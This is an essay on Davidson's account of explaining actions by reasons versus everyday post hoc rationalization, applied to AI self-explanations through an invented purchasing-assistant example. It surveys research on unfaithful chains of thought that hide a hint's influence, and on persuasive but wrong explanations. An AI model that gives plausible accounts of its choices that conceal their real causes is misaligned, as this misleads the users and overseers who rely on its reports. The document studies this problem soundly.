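# Davidsonian Rationalization and Post Hoc Rationalization in Explanations of AI Choices

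## Two meanings of "rationalize" and how AI research uses the word

In the philosophy of action, to rationalize an act is to explain it by the reason the agent acted on, whereas in everyday speech it is to give a reason that did not produce the act. The philosophical use owes much to Donald Davidson's 1963 paper "Actions, Reasons, and Causes". AI researchers use the word in both senses and in a few others. The statement that a model "rationalized its answer" may therefore mean that the model's explanation reveals why it gave that answer or conceals this.

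An invented example illustrates the difference. A buyer at a company uses a purchasing assistant built on a language model, a program trained on large amounts of text to generate text. The buyer gives the assistant a list of suppliers and asks it to choose one. It picks supplier B. When the buyer asks why, it replies that B delivers faster, which is true.

The choice behind that reply could have come about in several ways. In the delivery case, B's delivery times led the assistant to choose it, and the assistant would have picked another supplier had B been slower. In the praise case, the assistant chose B because the buyer had said earlier in the conversation that B was always a pleasure to deal with. The reply then leaves out the operative reason, which is the reason the agent in fact acted on. In the list case, the assistant chose B because it was at the top of the list, and would have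 picked any supplier in that position. The list was not a ranking, so nobody would defend the purchase by pointing out that B came first. B's position was a mere cause, meaning that it produced the choice without being a reason for it.

The reply is identical in all three cases. It is true of B in each, but as an explanation of the choice it is true only in the delivery case. A real choice can have more than one motive. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* gives the example of someone who hoovers early in the morning because there will be no time later and also because the noise will annoy an inconsiderate neighbour. Delivery times and praise could likewise both have motivated the assistant, and then its reply would be true but incomplete.

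A Davidsonian rationalization explains an act by citing the agent's own reason, which must both fit the act and have caused it in the right way. A reason fits an act when, from the agent's point of view, it counts in favor of the act. Fit alone is not enough, because fast delivery is a fitting reason for buying from B in all three histories. "B delivers faster" rationalizes the choice, in Davidson's sense, only in the delivery case. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses the word in this sense when it says that an explanation citing Othello's jealousy does not rationalize his killing Desdemona, because his reason was her supposed infidelity.

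Post hoc rationalization, the everyday sense of the word, means giving a reason for an act when that reason did not produce it. The psychoanalyst Ernest Jones brought this sense into psychology in 1908. The assistant's replies in the praise and list cases are post hoc rationalizations. People who rationalize in this way are not necessarily lying, since they may believe the reason they give. And although "post hoc" is Latin for "after this", an explanation is not a post hoc rationalization just because it comes after the act. In the delivery case, the assistant also explained its choice after making it, but the explanation was a true account of the choice.

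### Justifying, motivating and explanatory reasons

Part of the confusion comes from the word "reason", which has more than one meaning when applied to action. A justifying reason, which philosophers more often call a "normative" reason, is a consideration that counts in favour of an act. If the production line will run out of parts in four days and B delivers in three, that is a justifying reason for choosing B. It may not settle the choice, because if B also charges twice the usual price, the buyer has a reason against B and must weigh the two.

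Most philosophers take justifying reasons to be facts, which is awkward when an agent has bad information. Suppose the delivery times in the assistant's file are years old and B is now the slowest supplier on the list. On the objectivist view, speed is then not a justifying reason to choose B, whatever the file contains. Perspectivists disagree, because they think an agent's reasons depend on what the agent knows and believes. In a case from Bernard Williams, a man orders a gin and tonic and receives a glass of petrol that looks just like one. Perspectivists hold that he has a reason to drink it. The notion of a fitting reason, in the sense given above, is compatible with both views, since it concerns only how things stand from the agent's point of view.

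A motivating reason, also called an operative reason, is the consideration that the agent saw as favouring the act and that guided it. A reason that favours an act may or may not be the one that motivates it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a government that taxes sugary drinks. The fact that the tax will reduce child obesity favours it and may well be the government's reason for it, but the government may also have wanted to benefit a low-sugar drinks company in which certain ministers hold shares. In the praise case, too, a good reason was available but the choice was based on something else.

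An explanatory reason is any fact that helps to explain why an act occurred. In the list case, B's place on the list explains the choice, although it neither favours B nor motivates anyone. Explanatory and motivating reasons can differ even when an agent plainly acts on a reason. If John punches Peter because he has found out that Peter betrayed him, the betrayal motivates John, while the fact that John knows of it explains the punch. Similarly, in the delivery case, B's speed favours B, while the fact that the assistant's file gave B the shortest delivery time explains the choice. According to the current edition of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action*, recent authors tend to distinguish these two kinds of reason, whereas older work often did not. Whether a language model can have a motivating reason is disputed, but the supplier example assumes that it has one.

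A buyer who asks "why B?" may want any of these. If the buyer wants to know whether B is a sound choice, "B delivers faster" is a good answer in all three cases, because the buyer can check the delivery times and place the order. If the buyer wants to know what the assistant bases its choices on, perhaps because the assistant will choose again tomorrow from a different list, the same answer is misleading in the praise case and the list case. A post hoc rationalization can still supply a justification, but it does harm when the buyer mistakes that justification for an explanation of what led the assistant to choose B.

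### Faithful and plausible explanations

Research on language models uses its own terms for the same problem. A chain of thought is the reasoning text that a language model writes before its final answer. A self-explanation is text that an AI system writes to explain its output or action. The assistant's reply to the buyer is a self-explanation. If the assistant had compared the suppliers in writing before naming B, that comparison would have been a chain of thought.

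Researchers ask whether either kind of text is faithful. *LLM Self-Explanations Fail Semantic Invariance* (2026) takes from earlier work by Jacovi and Goldberg the distinction between a faithful explanation, which accurately reflects the model's decision process, and a plausible one, which merely sounds reasonable to humans. "B delivers faster" is plausible in all three cases but faithful in only one. "I chose B because it stood first on the list" would be faithful in the list case, though most buyers would find it absurd.

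That last sentence also shows that faithfulness is a broader notion than Davidsonian rationalization. It is faithful because it gives what produced the choice, but it does not rationalize the choice in Davidson's sense, because the cause it gives is not a reason on which anyone acted.

Faithfulness does not make a choice correct, either. According to *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026), a model may get a prediction wrong and still explain faithfully how it arrived there. If an assistant picks the slowest supplier because it read the outdated file, and cites the delivery times in that file, its explanation is faithful and the buyer knows which file to update. The same paper cites experiments in which people often found self-explanations persuasive even when the model's prediction was incorrect, an effect Ajwani and colleagues named "adversarial helpfulness". Such explanations are dangerous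 because readers who judge them by how sensible they sound will miss the errors.

*LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation* (2026) argues that a model that writes a fluent rationale deserves credit for generating a rationale but not for explaining the decision, because a reason can sound right whether or not the decision came from it. Such text can still communicate a possible reason, summarize a pattern or suggest a hypothesis.

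### What AI researchers call rationalization

Ehsan, Harrison and colleagues (2017), in *Rationalization*, used the word for a technique they recommended. They defined AI rationalization as producing an explanation of an agent's behaviour as if a human had performed it. They observed that people are not always fully conscious of their reasons for acting and invent plausible explanations on the spot when pressed. Listeners accept these explanations as giving some insight into the speaker's mind. A machine could do the same, in language that non-experts understand and quickly enough for real-time use. The explanation need not accurately reflect the decision process, but Ehsan and colleagues did require that it give some insight into what the agent is doing.

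The researchers tested their method on *Frogger*, an arcade game in which the player crosses the screen from bottom to top while avoiding obstacles. Twelve people from three continents played it while thinking aloud and then matched their transcribed remarks to particular moves, which gave 225 pairs of actions and rationalizations. From these pairs the researchers wrote a grammar, a set of rules that supplies a sentence for any triple of starting state, action and resulting state. They used the grammar to generate training text for an encoder-decoder network, a type of neural network common in machine translation, which learned to turn such triples into English. They held out a fifth of the examples under each rule for testing and checked whether the network's sentence matched the rule behind the test sentence. It did in 77.7 per cent of cases on a map with 25 per cent obstacles, 68.7 per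 cent with 50 per cent obstacles and 80 per cent with 75 per cent obstacles. Always choosing the most common rule scored between 16.8 and 20.4 per cent, and picking sentences at random scored zero.

This accuracy was measured against the grammar, which captured what human players tend to say in a given position. The triples held the player's coordinates and the layout of the map before and after the move, but nothing about how an agent had ranked its options. Two agents that made the same move for different reasons would have received the same sentence. The researchers generated a sentence for every possible triple in the environment, whether or not an agent would ever have chosen that move. The scores therefore show that the network learned what a human would say and when, but they give no evidence about why an agent moved.

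In the second experiment, Ehsan and colleagues tested how satisfying people found the rationalizations. They recruited 53 adults through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs, and asked them to imagine sitting inside a protective dome while robots fetched the food they needed to survive. Three robots performed the task identically, but one gave the network's rationalizations, one only announced its moves ("I will move right"), and one displayed only utility values. After watching three videos of successes and three of failures, the participants ranked the robots by how satisfying they found what each expressed. The rationalizing robot received the most first places, the announcing robot the most second places and the numerical robot the most third places, and every pairwise difference was statistically significant. One participant praised the rationalizing robot for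 showing "what it's doing and why".

That participant had no grounds for the "why". Only the robot ranked last showed the kind of quantity that such agents commonly use to make choices. The ranking is decent evidence that people like explanations in a human style, but it isn't evidence that the explanations were true, and Ehsan and colleagues did not claim it was. They left for later work the question of how inaccurate a rationalization can get before people lose confidence in the agent.

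Two years later, largely the same group dropped the word. Ehsan, Tambwekar and colleagues (2019), in *Automated Rationale Generation*, preferred "rationale generation", partly because "rationalization" may connote making excuses, and partly to signal that agency lies with the person who interprets the text. A rationale in their sense still need not reveal how the agent really decided. They trained two versions of the new system. One received a seven-by-seven window of squares around the frog, about as much as an agent needed to play well, and the other received the whole board. For the same move to the right, the window version wrote that there were cars to the left and in front, while the whole-board version wrote that the move put the frog nearer the centre, with more time to react. Both reasons fit the move, but the method could not determine which of them, if either, had anything to do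 with the agent's choice.

In natural language processing (NLP), "rationalization" has also become a neutral technical term. The survey *Rationalization for Explainable NLP* (2023) uses it to mean explaining a model's output in natural language, and proposes a subfield called "Rational AI" around such methods. These methods are attractive because non-experts can understand the explanations. But being easy to understand doesn't establish how an explanation relates to the process that produced the output.

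In *Improving Language Model Personas via Rationalization with Psychological Scaffolds*, Joshi, Ren and colleagues (2025) applied the word to explanations of people's behaviour instead of machines'. They wanted language models to predict how a particular person would answer a survey question or rate a film. Prompts for this task usually include a persona, a description made up of the person's demographic data and some of their earlier answers. Joshi and colleagues added a rationale for each earlier answer, and they define rationalization as an attempt to understand other people's behaviour through "explanations based on assumed mental states". For example, if someone reports not being very focused on their career, the explanation could be that they believe life is dull and chasing promotions wastes time, or that a personal matter takes priority for the moment.

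This is close to Davidson's sense, since it explains what a person did by the beliefs and attitudes that made doing it seem reasonable to them. The word "assumed" marks the difference. In Davidson's sense, the reason must be the agent's own and must have caused the act. Here, a language model writes the rationale from the persona, the answer and, in most versions, a psychological framework such as the Big Five personality traits. Joshi and colleagues acknowledge that the result may not reflect the person's true reasoning. Their instruction to the model also asks for the explanation "that the user would provide" for the answer, and what a person would provide can itself be a post hoc rationalization.

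Joshi and colleagues tested how well the rationales helped predict people's further answers, using data from 750 respondents to American opinion surveys and 100 users of a film-rating dataset. Personas with rationales consistently predicted better than personas with only demographic data and earlier answers. In a pilot on some of the survey data, they did nearly as well as personas with rationales written by people. The improvement over personas without rationales suggests that the rationales capture something about the person. It cannot show that they give the reason that actually led to the answer, because a rationale describing the typical outlook of people who give such answers would presumably help too. GPT-4 explained one person's dissatisfaction with their job by paperwork and bureaucracy under one framework, too little social contact under another, and monotony under a third, and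 it is unlikely that all of these moved the person.

In 2026 papers on chains of thought, "rationalize" has become a criticism. Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026), in *Catching rationalization in the act*, write that a model rationalizes when its chain of thought supports a pre-determined answer, such as one suggested by a hint in the question, without acknowledging the hint. In the praise case, the assistant would do this if it wrote out a comparison of delivery times before choosing B. Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, use "post-hoc reasoning" for cases where the model has determined its answer before the chain of thought begins, and call that answer "pre-committed". Peng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating Post-Hoc Rationalization in Reverse Chain-of-Thought Generation*, find post-hoc rationalization in a method of making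 training data in which a model receives a question and its answer and has to write reasoning that leads from one to the other.

These complaints differ slightly. Mirtaheri and Belkin object to a concealed influence. Cox and colleagues define rationalization by the order of events, with the answer coming before the reasoning. Such an answer may still rest on the consideration the text cites, as when the assistant settles on B because of the delivery times and only then writes them out. In the set-up of Peng and colleagues, the model that writes the reasoning did not choose the answer, so its text cannot report how it chose. Their worry is practical, because other models learn from such texts and must later reason without seeing the answer.

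The table shows, for each use of "rationalize," whether the explanation must correctly describe what produced the output (or the act, when the word is applied to people).

| Use | What "rationalization" names | Must the explanation be true of what produced the output? |
|---|---|---|
| Davidsonian rationalization | Explaining an act by the agent's own reason | Yes |
| Post hoc rationalization | Offering a reason that did not produce the act | No; a true explanation would not count as one |
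| Ehsan and colleagues (2017) | Describing an agent's move as a human player would | No; some insight into what the agent is doing is enough |
| *Rationalization for Explainable NLP* | Explaining a model's output in natural language | Left open; non-experts must understand it |
| Joshi and colleagues | Explaining a person's answer by assumed mental states | No; it has to be plausible and to improve prediction |
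| Mirtaheri and Belkin | Reasoning that supports a pre-determined answer and omits the hint behind it | No; the omission is the fault |
| Peng and colleagues | Reasoning that works backward from a visible answer | No; the answer came from elsewhere |

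## Davidson's account of explaining an act by the agent's reason

"Actions, Reasons, and Causes" is the first paper in Davidson's (2001) *Essays on Actions and Events*. He presented it in 1963, when the prevailing view, inspired by Ludwig Wittgenstein, was that an agent's reasons do not cause what the agent does. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Donald Davidson*, philosophers of that school thought that a causal explanation shows an event to be an instance of some regularity, as when laws about gases under pressure explain a kettle's whistling. Giving a reason, they thought, instead shows how an act fits into a larger pattern of rational behaviour. Davidson agreed that reasons do this but argued that a reason must also cause the act if it is to explain it.

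Davidson opens by asking how a reason is related to an act when the reason explains the act "by giving the agent's reason for doing what he did". He calls such explanations rationalizations. The definition covers explanations given by the agent or by somebody else.

### The primary reason

On Davidson's account, a reason explains an act only if it lets us see something that the agent saw, or thought he saw, in doing it. We learn little from hearing that the act appealed to him, because we want to know what about it appealed. Anyone who acts for a reason must therefore have a pro attitude towards acts of some kind and believe that this act is of that kind. Davidson counts any favourable attitude as a pro attitude, including desires, urges, moral views, economic prejudices, social conventions and private goals. These attitudes can last a lifetime, like a love of children, or a moment, like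 a whim. Someone can have a pro attitude towards an act without approving of it. For example, a man may have a lifelong yen to drink a can of paint and never think, even as he gives in to it, that drinking paint is worth doing.

Davidson calls the attitude and the belief together the primary reason. People rarely state both, since listeners can usually infer one from the other. A sailor who says he is easing the jib because that will stop the mainsail from backing need not add that he wants to stop it. Sometimes naming an emotion is enough. When we hear that someone poisoned a rival out of jealousy, we know roughly what jealous people want and can guess what the poisoner thought the poison would achieve. Davidson accepts this as an explanation because he requires only that we see in outline how to construct a primary reason. He is more lenient here than the encyclopedia entry that says jealousy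 does not rationalize Othello's killing of Desdemona.

### One act under several descriptions

Davidson imagines that he flips a switch, turns on the light, illuminates the room and unknowingly alerts a prowler that he is home. He counts this as one act with four descriptions. He flipped the switch because he wanted to turn on the light. That reason explains the flipping but not the alerting, even though they are the same act. If a reason explained an act under every description, he would have to say that he alerted the prowler because he wanted the light on. So a reason explains an act only "under a description", a phrase that comes from Elizabeth Anscombe's *Intention*.

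Under Davidson's first condition, C1, R is an agent's primary reason for doing A, described as d, only if R consists of a pro attitude towards acts with a certain property and a belief that A, so described, has that property. The wording is general because wants are less specific than acts. Davidson turned on the light at an exact moment and in an exact way, but any number of other ways of flipping the switch would have given him what he wanted.

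The purchasing assistant's choice also has several descriptions. Suppose the buyer praised B earlier in the conversation, and grant again that the assistant has wants and beliefs. Then "chose B" and "chose the supplier the buyer praised" describe the same act. If the assistant wanted quick delivery and believed that B was the quickest, those attitudes explain why it chose B, but not why it chose the supplier the buyer had praised. Choosing a praised supplier was then as incidental as alerting the prowler. If instead it wanted to please the buyer and believed that picking a praised supplier would do so, its attitudes explain the act under both descriptions. So a buyer who asks "why did you choose the one I praised?" and hears "B delivers faster" has received an explanation of the act under a different description. That explanation may be true, but it doesn't settle whether the praise mattered.

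### Anaemic justification and false belief

One can build a short argument for an act from the agent's attitude and belief. In "Intending" (1978), Davidson describes a cook who adds sage to a stew. The cook thinks it desirable to improve the taste and believes that sage will improve it, so there is something desirable about adding sage. Because one can always construct such an argument, every rationalization justifies the act in the sense that, from the agent's point of view, there was something to be said for it. Davidson calls this sense "somewhat anaemic". It covers the paint drinker's act, and it would cover a poisoning too. A rationalization doesn't show that the act was wise or decent, or even that the agent thought it the best thing to do.

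The belief does not have to be true. If someone steps on a stranger's toes in revenge, his belief that the stranger stepped on his explains the act even if the stranger never did. Davidson's example of the two Londons combines this point with the one about descriptions. A man who wants to go to London, England, boards a plane marked "London" that is actually going to London, Ontario. His want and his mistaken belief explain why he boarded the plane marked "London", but they don't explain his boarding a plane for Ontario as an intentional act, because he did not intend to do that.

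False beliefs also show that a primary reason is not quite the same as an operative reason. In *Reasons for Action*, Hieronymi (2011) describes Erin, who leaves a room because she wrongly thinks a meeting is over. Erin took the end of the meeting to favour leaving. But Hieronymi holds that something that is not the case cannot explain something that is, so the explanation has to cite Erin's belief. (Jonathan Dancy, whom she criticizes, accepts that the end of the meeting explains why Erin left, although the meeting went on.) The operative reason is thus what the agent's belief is about, whereas Davidson's primary reason is the belief itself together with the attitude it serves. For most purposes one can infer either from the other, since anyone who knows what Erin believed and wanted also knows what she thought favoured leaving.

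### The argument that the reason must be a cause

A person can have a reason for an act and do the act, but not for that reason. Davidson makes this point against A. I. Melden, using Melden's example of a driver who raises his arm to signal a turn. A driver could be approaching a turn, know that he ought to signal and that raising his arm is how to do it, and raise his arm, but only to wave to a friend. These facts show that he had a reason to raise his arm, but not that he raised it for that reason.

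Similarly, saying that a man exercised, and that he wanted to lose weight and thought exercise would do it, is different from saying that he exercised because he wanted to lose weight and thought exercise would do it. Davidson asks what turns the first "and" into "because", and answers with his second condition, C2: "A primary reason for an action is its cause."

His opponents answered that giving a reason redescribes the act and so places it in a familiar pattern, as when we learn that a raised arm was a signal. Davidson accepts that reasons do this but thinks it leaves the question open. We also redescribe events by their causes, as when we say that an injured man was burned, so a redescription can be causal. And if the pattern is that of an act done for a reason, it contains the very relation that needs explaining. Davidson's argument for C2 is indirect. He argues that, without a satisfactory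 alternative, only a causal account promises to explain the connection between reasons and acts, so the strength of his argument depends on the weakness of its rivals.

Davidson also had to show that reasons can be causes. Critics objected that a want is a lasting state, whereas causes are events. He replied that people often cite states as causes, as when a bridge collapses because of a structural defect, and that there is usually a suitable event close by, such as a driver noticing that his turn is coming up. Critics also objected that causal explanation requires laws and that no strict law links wants and beliefs to acts. Davidson agreed that there is no such law but denied that the explanation needs one. Anyone who watches a rock break a window knows what broke it, although hardly anyone could predict which blows will break which windows. He also imagines that a hurricane reported on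 page 5 of Tuesday's *Times* causes a catastrophe reported on page 13 of Wednesday's *Tribune*. Nobody would look for a law connecting events on page 5 with events on page 13. Some law covers the two events, but under other descriptions. Likewise, the laws that cover reasons and acts may be neurological, chemical or physical. Explaining an act by nerve cells therefore need not compete with explaining it by reasons, because both explanations may describe the same cause.

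### Charles, and being wrong about one's own reason

Another objection was that people know their own reasons infallibly and without observation, which is not how anyone knows a causal relation. Davidson denied that people are infallible about their reasons. His example is a speaker who says, "I am poisoning Charles because I want to save him pain." The speaker may be wrong about the poisoning, since he may be drinking from the poisoned cup himself by mistake. He may also be wrong about his reason. He wants to save Charles pain, but he also wants Charles out of the way. Only one of these motives pleases him, and he can be mistaken about which one made him act.

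Both motives satisfy C1, because each combines something the poisoner wants with a belief that poisoning Charles will bring it about, and each gives him something to say for the act. If the poisoner acted to get rid of Charles, then "to save him pain" is a fitting reason that he really had, and his explanation fails only C2. Confirming that his motive of mercy was genuine would not reveal that the explanation is false. This is a post hoc rationalization, though Davidson does not call it one, and his theory can account for it as a mistaken claim about the operative reason.

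A post hoc rationalization can also cite a reason that the agent did not have at the time, and then it fails C1 as well. The praise case could be of either kind. The assistant may have wanted quick delivery all along but chose because of the praise, which would make the case like the poisoner's. Or it may not have considered speed until the buyer asked, in which case there was no such primary reason to cause the choice.

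Davidson thought that people usually know their reasons without evidence and only rarely accept evidence that they were wrong. He offered no data on the frequency of such mistakes, and his theory does not depend on how rare they are. Two of his other remarks suggest why they might be easy to make. What later looks like the reason for an act was often only one of many considerations the agent had at the time. And the reason with the most causal force need not be the one the agent thinks best, which is how his essay on weakness of will allows for people acting against their own judgement. Someone who explains an act by giving the best reason they had may therefore be wrong about why they acted.

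### Why fit and cause together are not enough

C1 and C2 are necessary conditions, and Davidson claimed no more than that in the 1963 paper, as Speaks (2004) points out in his notes on *Davidson's "Actions, Reasons, and Causes"*. A reason can fit an act and cause it without being the reason for which the agent acted. This happens when the reason causes the act through what philosophers call a deviant causal chain.

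Some of these causal chains go wrong outside the agent. In an example that Davidson takes from Daniel Bennett, a man shoots at someone and misses, but the shot stampedes a herd of wild pigs, which trample the victim to death. The man fired because he wanted the victim dead, and his shot caused the death, but it is doubtful that he killed the victim intentionally. David Armstrong proposed that, for an act to be intentional, events must roughly follow the agent's practical reasoning. They did not in this case, because the gunman reasoned that pulling the trigger would send a bullet into the victim, and the bullet missed.

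In his 1973 essay "Freedom to Act", Davidson doubted that Armstrong's answer could work for causal chains that go astray inside the agent. A climber holding another man on a rope wants to be rid of the weight and the danger, and he knows that he could get rid of them by loosening his hold. This want and this belief so unnerve him that he loosens his hold. They are a reason to loosen it, and they cause him to do so without any outside event in between. Yet he may never have chosen to let go, and he did not do it intentionally. One could require that the belief and the want first cause a further want, to loosen his hold, but this leaves open how they caused the further want and how that want caused the loosening. Davidson wrote that he despaired of spelling out the right way for attitudes to cause an act.

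The climber's case is neither a Davidsonian rationalization nor an ordinary post hoc rationalization. A witness who says that the climber let go because he wanted to be rid of the weight correctly names a cause of the event, but wrongly presents it as the climber's reason for letting go, since he did not let go for a reason.

Philosophers have proposed several ways to supply the missing condition. A proposal outlined by Speaks distinguishes basic acts, such as opening one's hand, from acts that people do by doing something else, such as killing someone by firing a gun. A non-basic act is intentional only if it comes about according to the agent's plan, which rules out the killing by stampeding pigs. In a basic act, the agent must keep guiding the movement while it happens, which the climber seems not to do once his grip begins to slip. Whether this solves the problem depends on whether one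 can explain guidance without appealing to intention.

Moya (1998), in *Reason and Causation in Davidson's Theory of Action Explanation*, thinks the trouble comes from treating fit and cause as two independent requirements. He compares acting for a reason with drawing a conclusion. Someone who accepts an argument's premises draws its conclusion rationally only if they do so because they see that it follows. Similarly, Moya argues, a reason justifies a particular act only if the agent performs it because he perceives how the reason bears on the act. This explains much of what is odd about the climber, whose letting go is not a conclusion he draws from what he wants and believes. But Moya's condition faces the same problem, since a vivid perception that letting go would save him might be what unnerves the climber.

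Hieronymi proposes that an agent who acts for reasons takes certain considerations to settle the question of whether to act, thereby intends to act, and carries out that intention. The climber never settled whether to let go, so his case does not count as acting for reasons, and Hieronymi thinks the links in her account are too close to allow deviant cases. However, she leaves "settling" and "carrying out" unanalysed, and she grants that some readers will see her account as an analysis of acting for reasons that becomes an explanation only when someone fills in its parts.

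Davidson came to doubt that a full analysis is possible. Hieronymi quotes a later essay in which he says that nobody could pick out the right causal process without using notions such as evidence and good reason for believing, which go beyond the wants and beliefs he began with. Speaks mentions a more modest response, which divides the work between philosophy and empirical science, and asks whether it leaves Davidson's "because" as unexplained as his opponents'. In one respect it does, because nobody can yet state conditions that guarantee that a reason was the agent's reason. But C1 and C2 still rule out some explanations. The poisoner's wish to save Charles pain did not cause the poisoning in any way, so his claim about mercy is false whatever the right way of causing an act turns out to be.

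### The full and the thin use of "rationalize"

Philosophers use "rationalize" in two senses, and Davidson uses both. In 1963 he used it for the whole explanation, so that a reason rationalizes an act only if it was the agent's reason for doing it. Later, in "Intending", he described an act done with a certain intention as one "caused in the right way by attitudes and beliefs that rationalize it". Here "rationalize" means only that the attitudes and beliefs fit the act, since "caused in the right way" would be redundant if rationalizing already included causing. "Freedom to Act" contains both uses. Early on, beliefs and desires rationalize an act if they put it in a favourable light and let us reconstruct the agent's reasons and intention. A few pages later, Davidson asks how attitudes must cause acts "if they are to rationalize the action".

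In a footnote to *Action and Rationalization*, Asarnow (2021) notes the difference between the thin and full senses of "rationalization." He is interested in the formula that became standard in the philosophy of action, on which actions are bodily movements "caused and rationalized" by the agent's mental states. This formula uses the word in the thin sense, which means that the agent has a fitting reason. "Davidsonian rationalization" refers to the full sense.

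The difference matters because a reason can rationalize an act in the thin sense without having caused it. The poisoner's wish to save Charles pain rationalizes the poisoning in this sense even if it played no part in what he did. So a philosopher who says that the wish rationalizes the poisoning and a layman who says that the poisoner is rationalizing can both be right, and neither has claimed that mercy was his reason. Saying that a reason rationalizes an act explains why the agent acted only if "rationalizes" is meant in the full sense.

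Asarnow also explains why a causal theory needs the thin notion. The wish for light caused one event that was both the flipping of the switch and the alerting of the prowler, so causation cannot determine under which description the act was intentional, but fit can. Causation also cannot always determine which reason goes with which description. Someone might walk to the library to borrow a book, and walk on the sunny side of the street to avoid the ice on the other side. This is one walk, and both desires helped to cause it, but the wish to avoid ice need not be a reason for going to the library. Asarnow argues that counting the walk to the library and the walk on the sunny side as two events would not help, because they would still share their causes.

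He then proposes an account of fit in which mental states rationalize an act under a description if the norms of reasoning permit a move from those states to a decision to do the act so described. The agent need not have gone through the reasoning, and the norms permit moves that are foolish overall. In an example from Thomas Nagel, a thirsty person puts a coin into a pencil sharpener. If the person somehow believes that this will quench their thirst, the thirst and the belief rationalize the act, even though everything else they know counts against it. Because this test is so easy to pass, finding that a reason fits an act is weak evidence that the agent acted on it.

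### Philosophers who reject the causal condition

Philosophers who reject C2 still distinguish the reason someone acted on from a reason they merely had, but on other grounds. Capraru's *Why are people often rational?* defends the causal view but sets out several of their accounts. In his example, Amelie has two reasons to travel to Chicago, to meet Carol and to meet Steve, but goes only to meet Carol. Carl Ginet, as Capraru reports him, holds that the intention accompanying the trip makes this true. If Amelie intends to meet Carol by travelling, that is her reason, whether or not it caused her to go. George Wilson and Scott Sehon say that Amelie travels in order to meet Carol, and that such purposes do not reduce to causes.

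Capraru concedes that these replies meet Davidson's challenge but sets a new one. People's acts regularly fit their reasons, and we can predict the acts from the reasons with much better than chance accuracy. If reasons do not cause acts, this looks like a staggering coincidence. Ginet's side could answer that intentions cause acts and that people form their intentions in the light of their reasons. Capraru replies that "in the light of" either means that the reasons cause the intentions, which brings back the causal view, or leaves the match between them unexplained. He presents this argument as shifting the burden of proof, not as a refutation.

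Megan Fritts, another non-causalist whom Capraru discusses, gives an example that closely resembles the case of Charles. A woman says she is going to an egg stand because she plans to make omelettes. She does plan to make them, and she sincerely believes that this is her reason, but she is really going because she has a crush on the person who runs the stand. On Fritts's view, whether a reason explains her going depends on whether she would have gone without it. Backup reasons are a problem for this test, because if she had known her crush would be away, she might have gone for the omelettes alone. Fritts answers that in the nearest alternative situation she would not go, since her plan to make omelettes does not actually motivate her and something further would have to change before it did.

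Capraru offers a harder case, in which someone goes to the supermarket for discounted avocados and never thinks about the yogurt that is also running out. Without the discount, they might well have thought of the yogurt and might have gone anyway, but the avocados were still their reason for going. So an agent can act on a reason even if they would have done the same thing without it.

D'Oro, in *On an imaginary dialogue between a causalist and an anti-causalist*, departs furthest from Davidson. When her partner Mark wonders whether she went to a conference in Dublin for its theme or to see the city, she takes him to be asking which reason makes most sense of her going, given everything he knows about her. She grants that people invent nobler reasons afterwards and can be sincerely mistaken about their motives. To find the real reason, she would weigh the candidates against the person's other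 goals and ask, for example, whether she would still have gone if the conference had been in Reading. A causalist would ask the same question but treat the answer as evidence of a cause, so the two sides would often give the same verdict on Charles or on the assistant that chose B.

They disagree when two reasons make equally good sense of an act. D'Oro accepts that her method then gives no answer, and compares appealing to causes with deciding a tied tennis set by a game of football. She reports Alfred Mele's objection that there is a fact about why a real person acted even if nobody can ever discover it. The causalist in her dialogue illustrates this with Admiral Nelson, who went on deck at Trafalgar in full uniform and was shot. If he had briefly lost his memory and thought he was going for a stroll in the park, that would be why he went, even though no historian could ever know it. D'Oro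 answers that such psychological facts do not bear on which explanation is correct, and that reasons may sometimes be indeterminate. Her answer creates a problem for an account of post hoc rationalization. If a flattering story suits a man's character better than the truth does, and nobody can check what he would have done otherwise, anyone using her method will choose the flattering story. Ginet can still call that story false, because he judges it by the intention the man actually had.

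## Rationalizing in the everyday sense

When most people say that someone is rationalizing, they mean that the person is telling a flattering story about their own motives. Ernest Jones, a young British doctor and follower of Sigmund Freud, set out this sense in a short paper that he read in Salzburg in April 1908, at the first international congress of psychoanalysts. Freud (1929), in *To Ernest Jones on the occasion of his fiftieth birthday*, credited the paper with giving psychoanalysis "an indispensable term".

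In *Papers on Psycho-Analysis*, Jones (1913) observed that people feel bound, as rational creatures, to give a connected and logical account of themselves. If something they did might look irrational, they immediately justify it with a "false explanation that has a plausible ring of rationality". He called explanations that people make up mainly for themselves "evasions" and those they make up mainly for others "rationalisations", but he found the line between them so blurred that he suggested using "rationalisations" for both.

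One of Jones's examples is a man who grows up among Baptists and dislikes the idea of believing something merely because his friends do. He examines the evidence, finds it overwhelming, and takes offence if anyone says he is a Baptist because his father was. Another example is valerian, one of the evil-smelling drugs that doctors once gave to patients with hysteria because they thought the womb wandered about the body and the smell would drive it back into place. Experience did not support this theory, but doctors still treated most cases with the same drugs. Teachers of neurology had to give their students some reason for this, so they called the drugs "antispasmodics". According to Jones, the doctors were really following a tradition whose origin they had largely forgotten.

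Jones offered no measurements. He based his case against the Baptist on a comparison with a man from a Catholic family, who hears the same arguments and dismisses them as obvious fallacies. If upbringing decides how good the arguments look, the arguments alone cannot explain the belief. This is a sensible way to look for an unnoticed cause, and later experimenters did much the same under controlled conditions. Jones's view that the mind hides such causes because people find them unacceptable is more doubtful. A teacher who had never wondered why doctors prescribe valerian would also need something to tell the students, even with no unacceptable cause to hide.

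### A definition for beliefs, restated for acts

In 2015 the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel, who was working on rationalization with his colleague Jon Ellis, proposed a more exact definition. Like Jones's Baptist, it concerns beliefs. A person rationalizes a belief if and only if four conditions hold:

1. She holds the belief.
2. She tries to justify it explicitly, so that it will appear rational to her or to others.
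3. In doing so, she comes to accept one or more justifications as the rational grounds of her belief.
4. The causes of her belief are very different from those grounds.

Schwitzgebel's example is a woman whose newspaper seller gives her a $20 bill in change instead of a $1 bill. She decides she may keep it because the man should count properly and has sold her wet newspapers before. If she had seen another customer pocket the money, she would have thought it plainly wrong.

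The fourth condition uses the words "very different" because small mismatches are common and harmless. Someone may remember that Isaura told her a piece of news when it was Isaura's husband who did, but her belief still rests on the word of somebody she trusts. Justifications can also help cause a rationalized belief. The woman might have handed the money back if she had been unable to think of an excuse.

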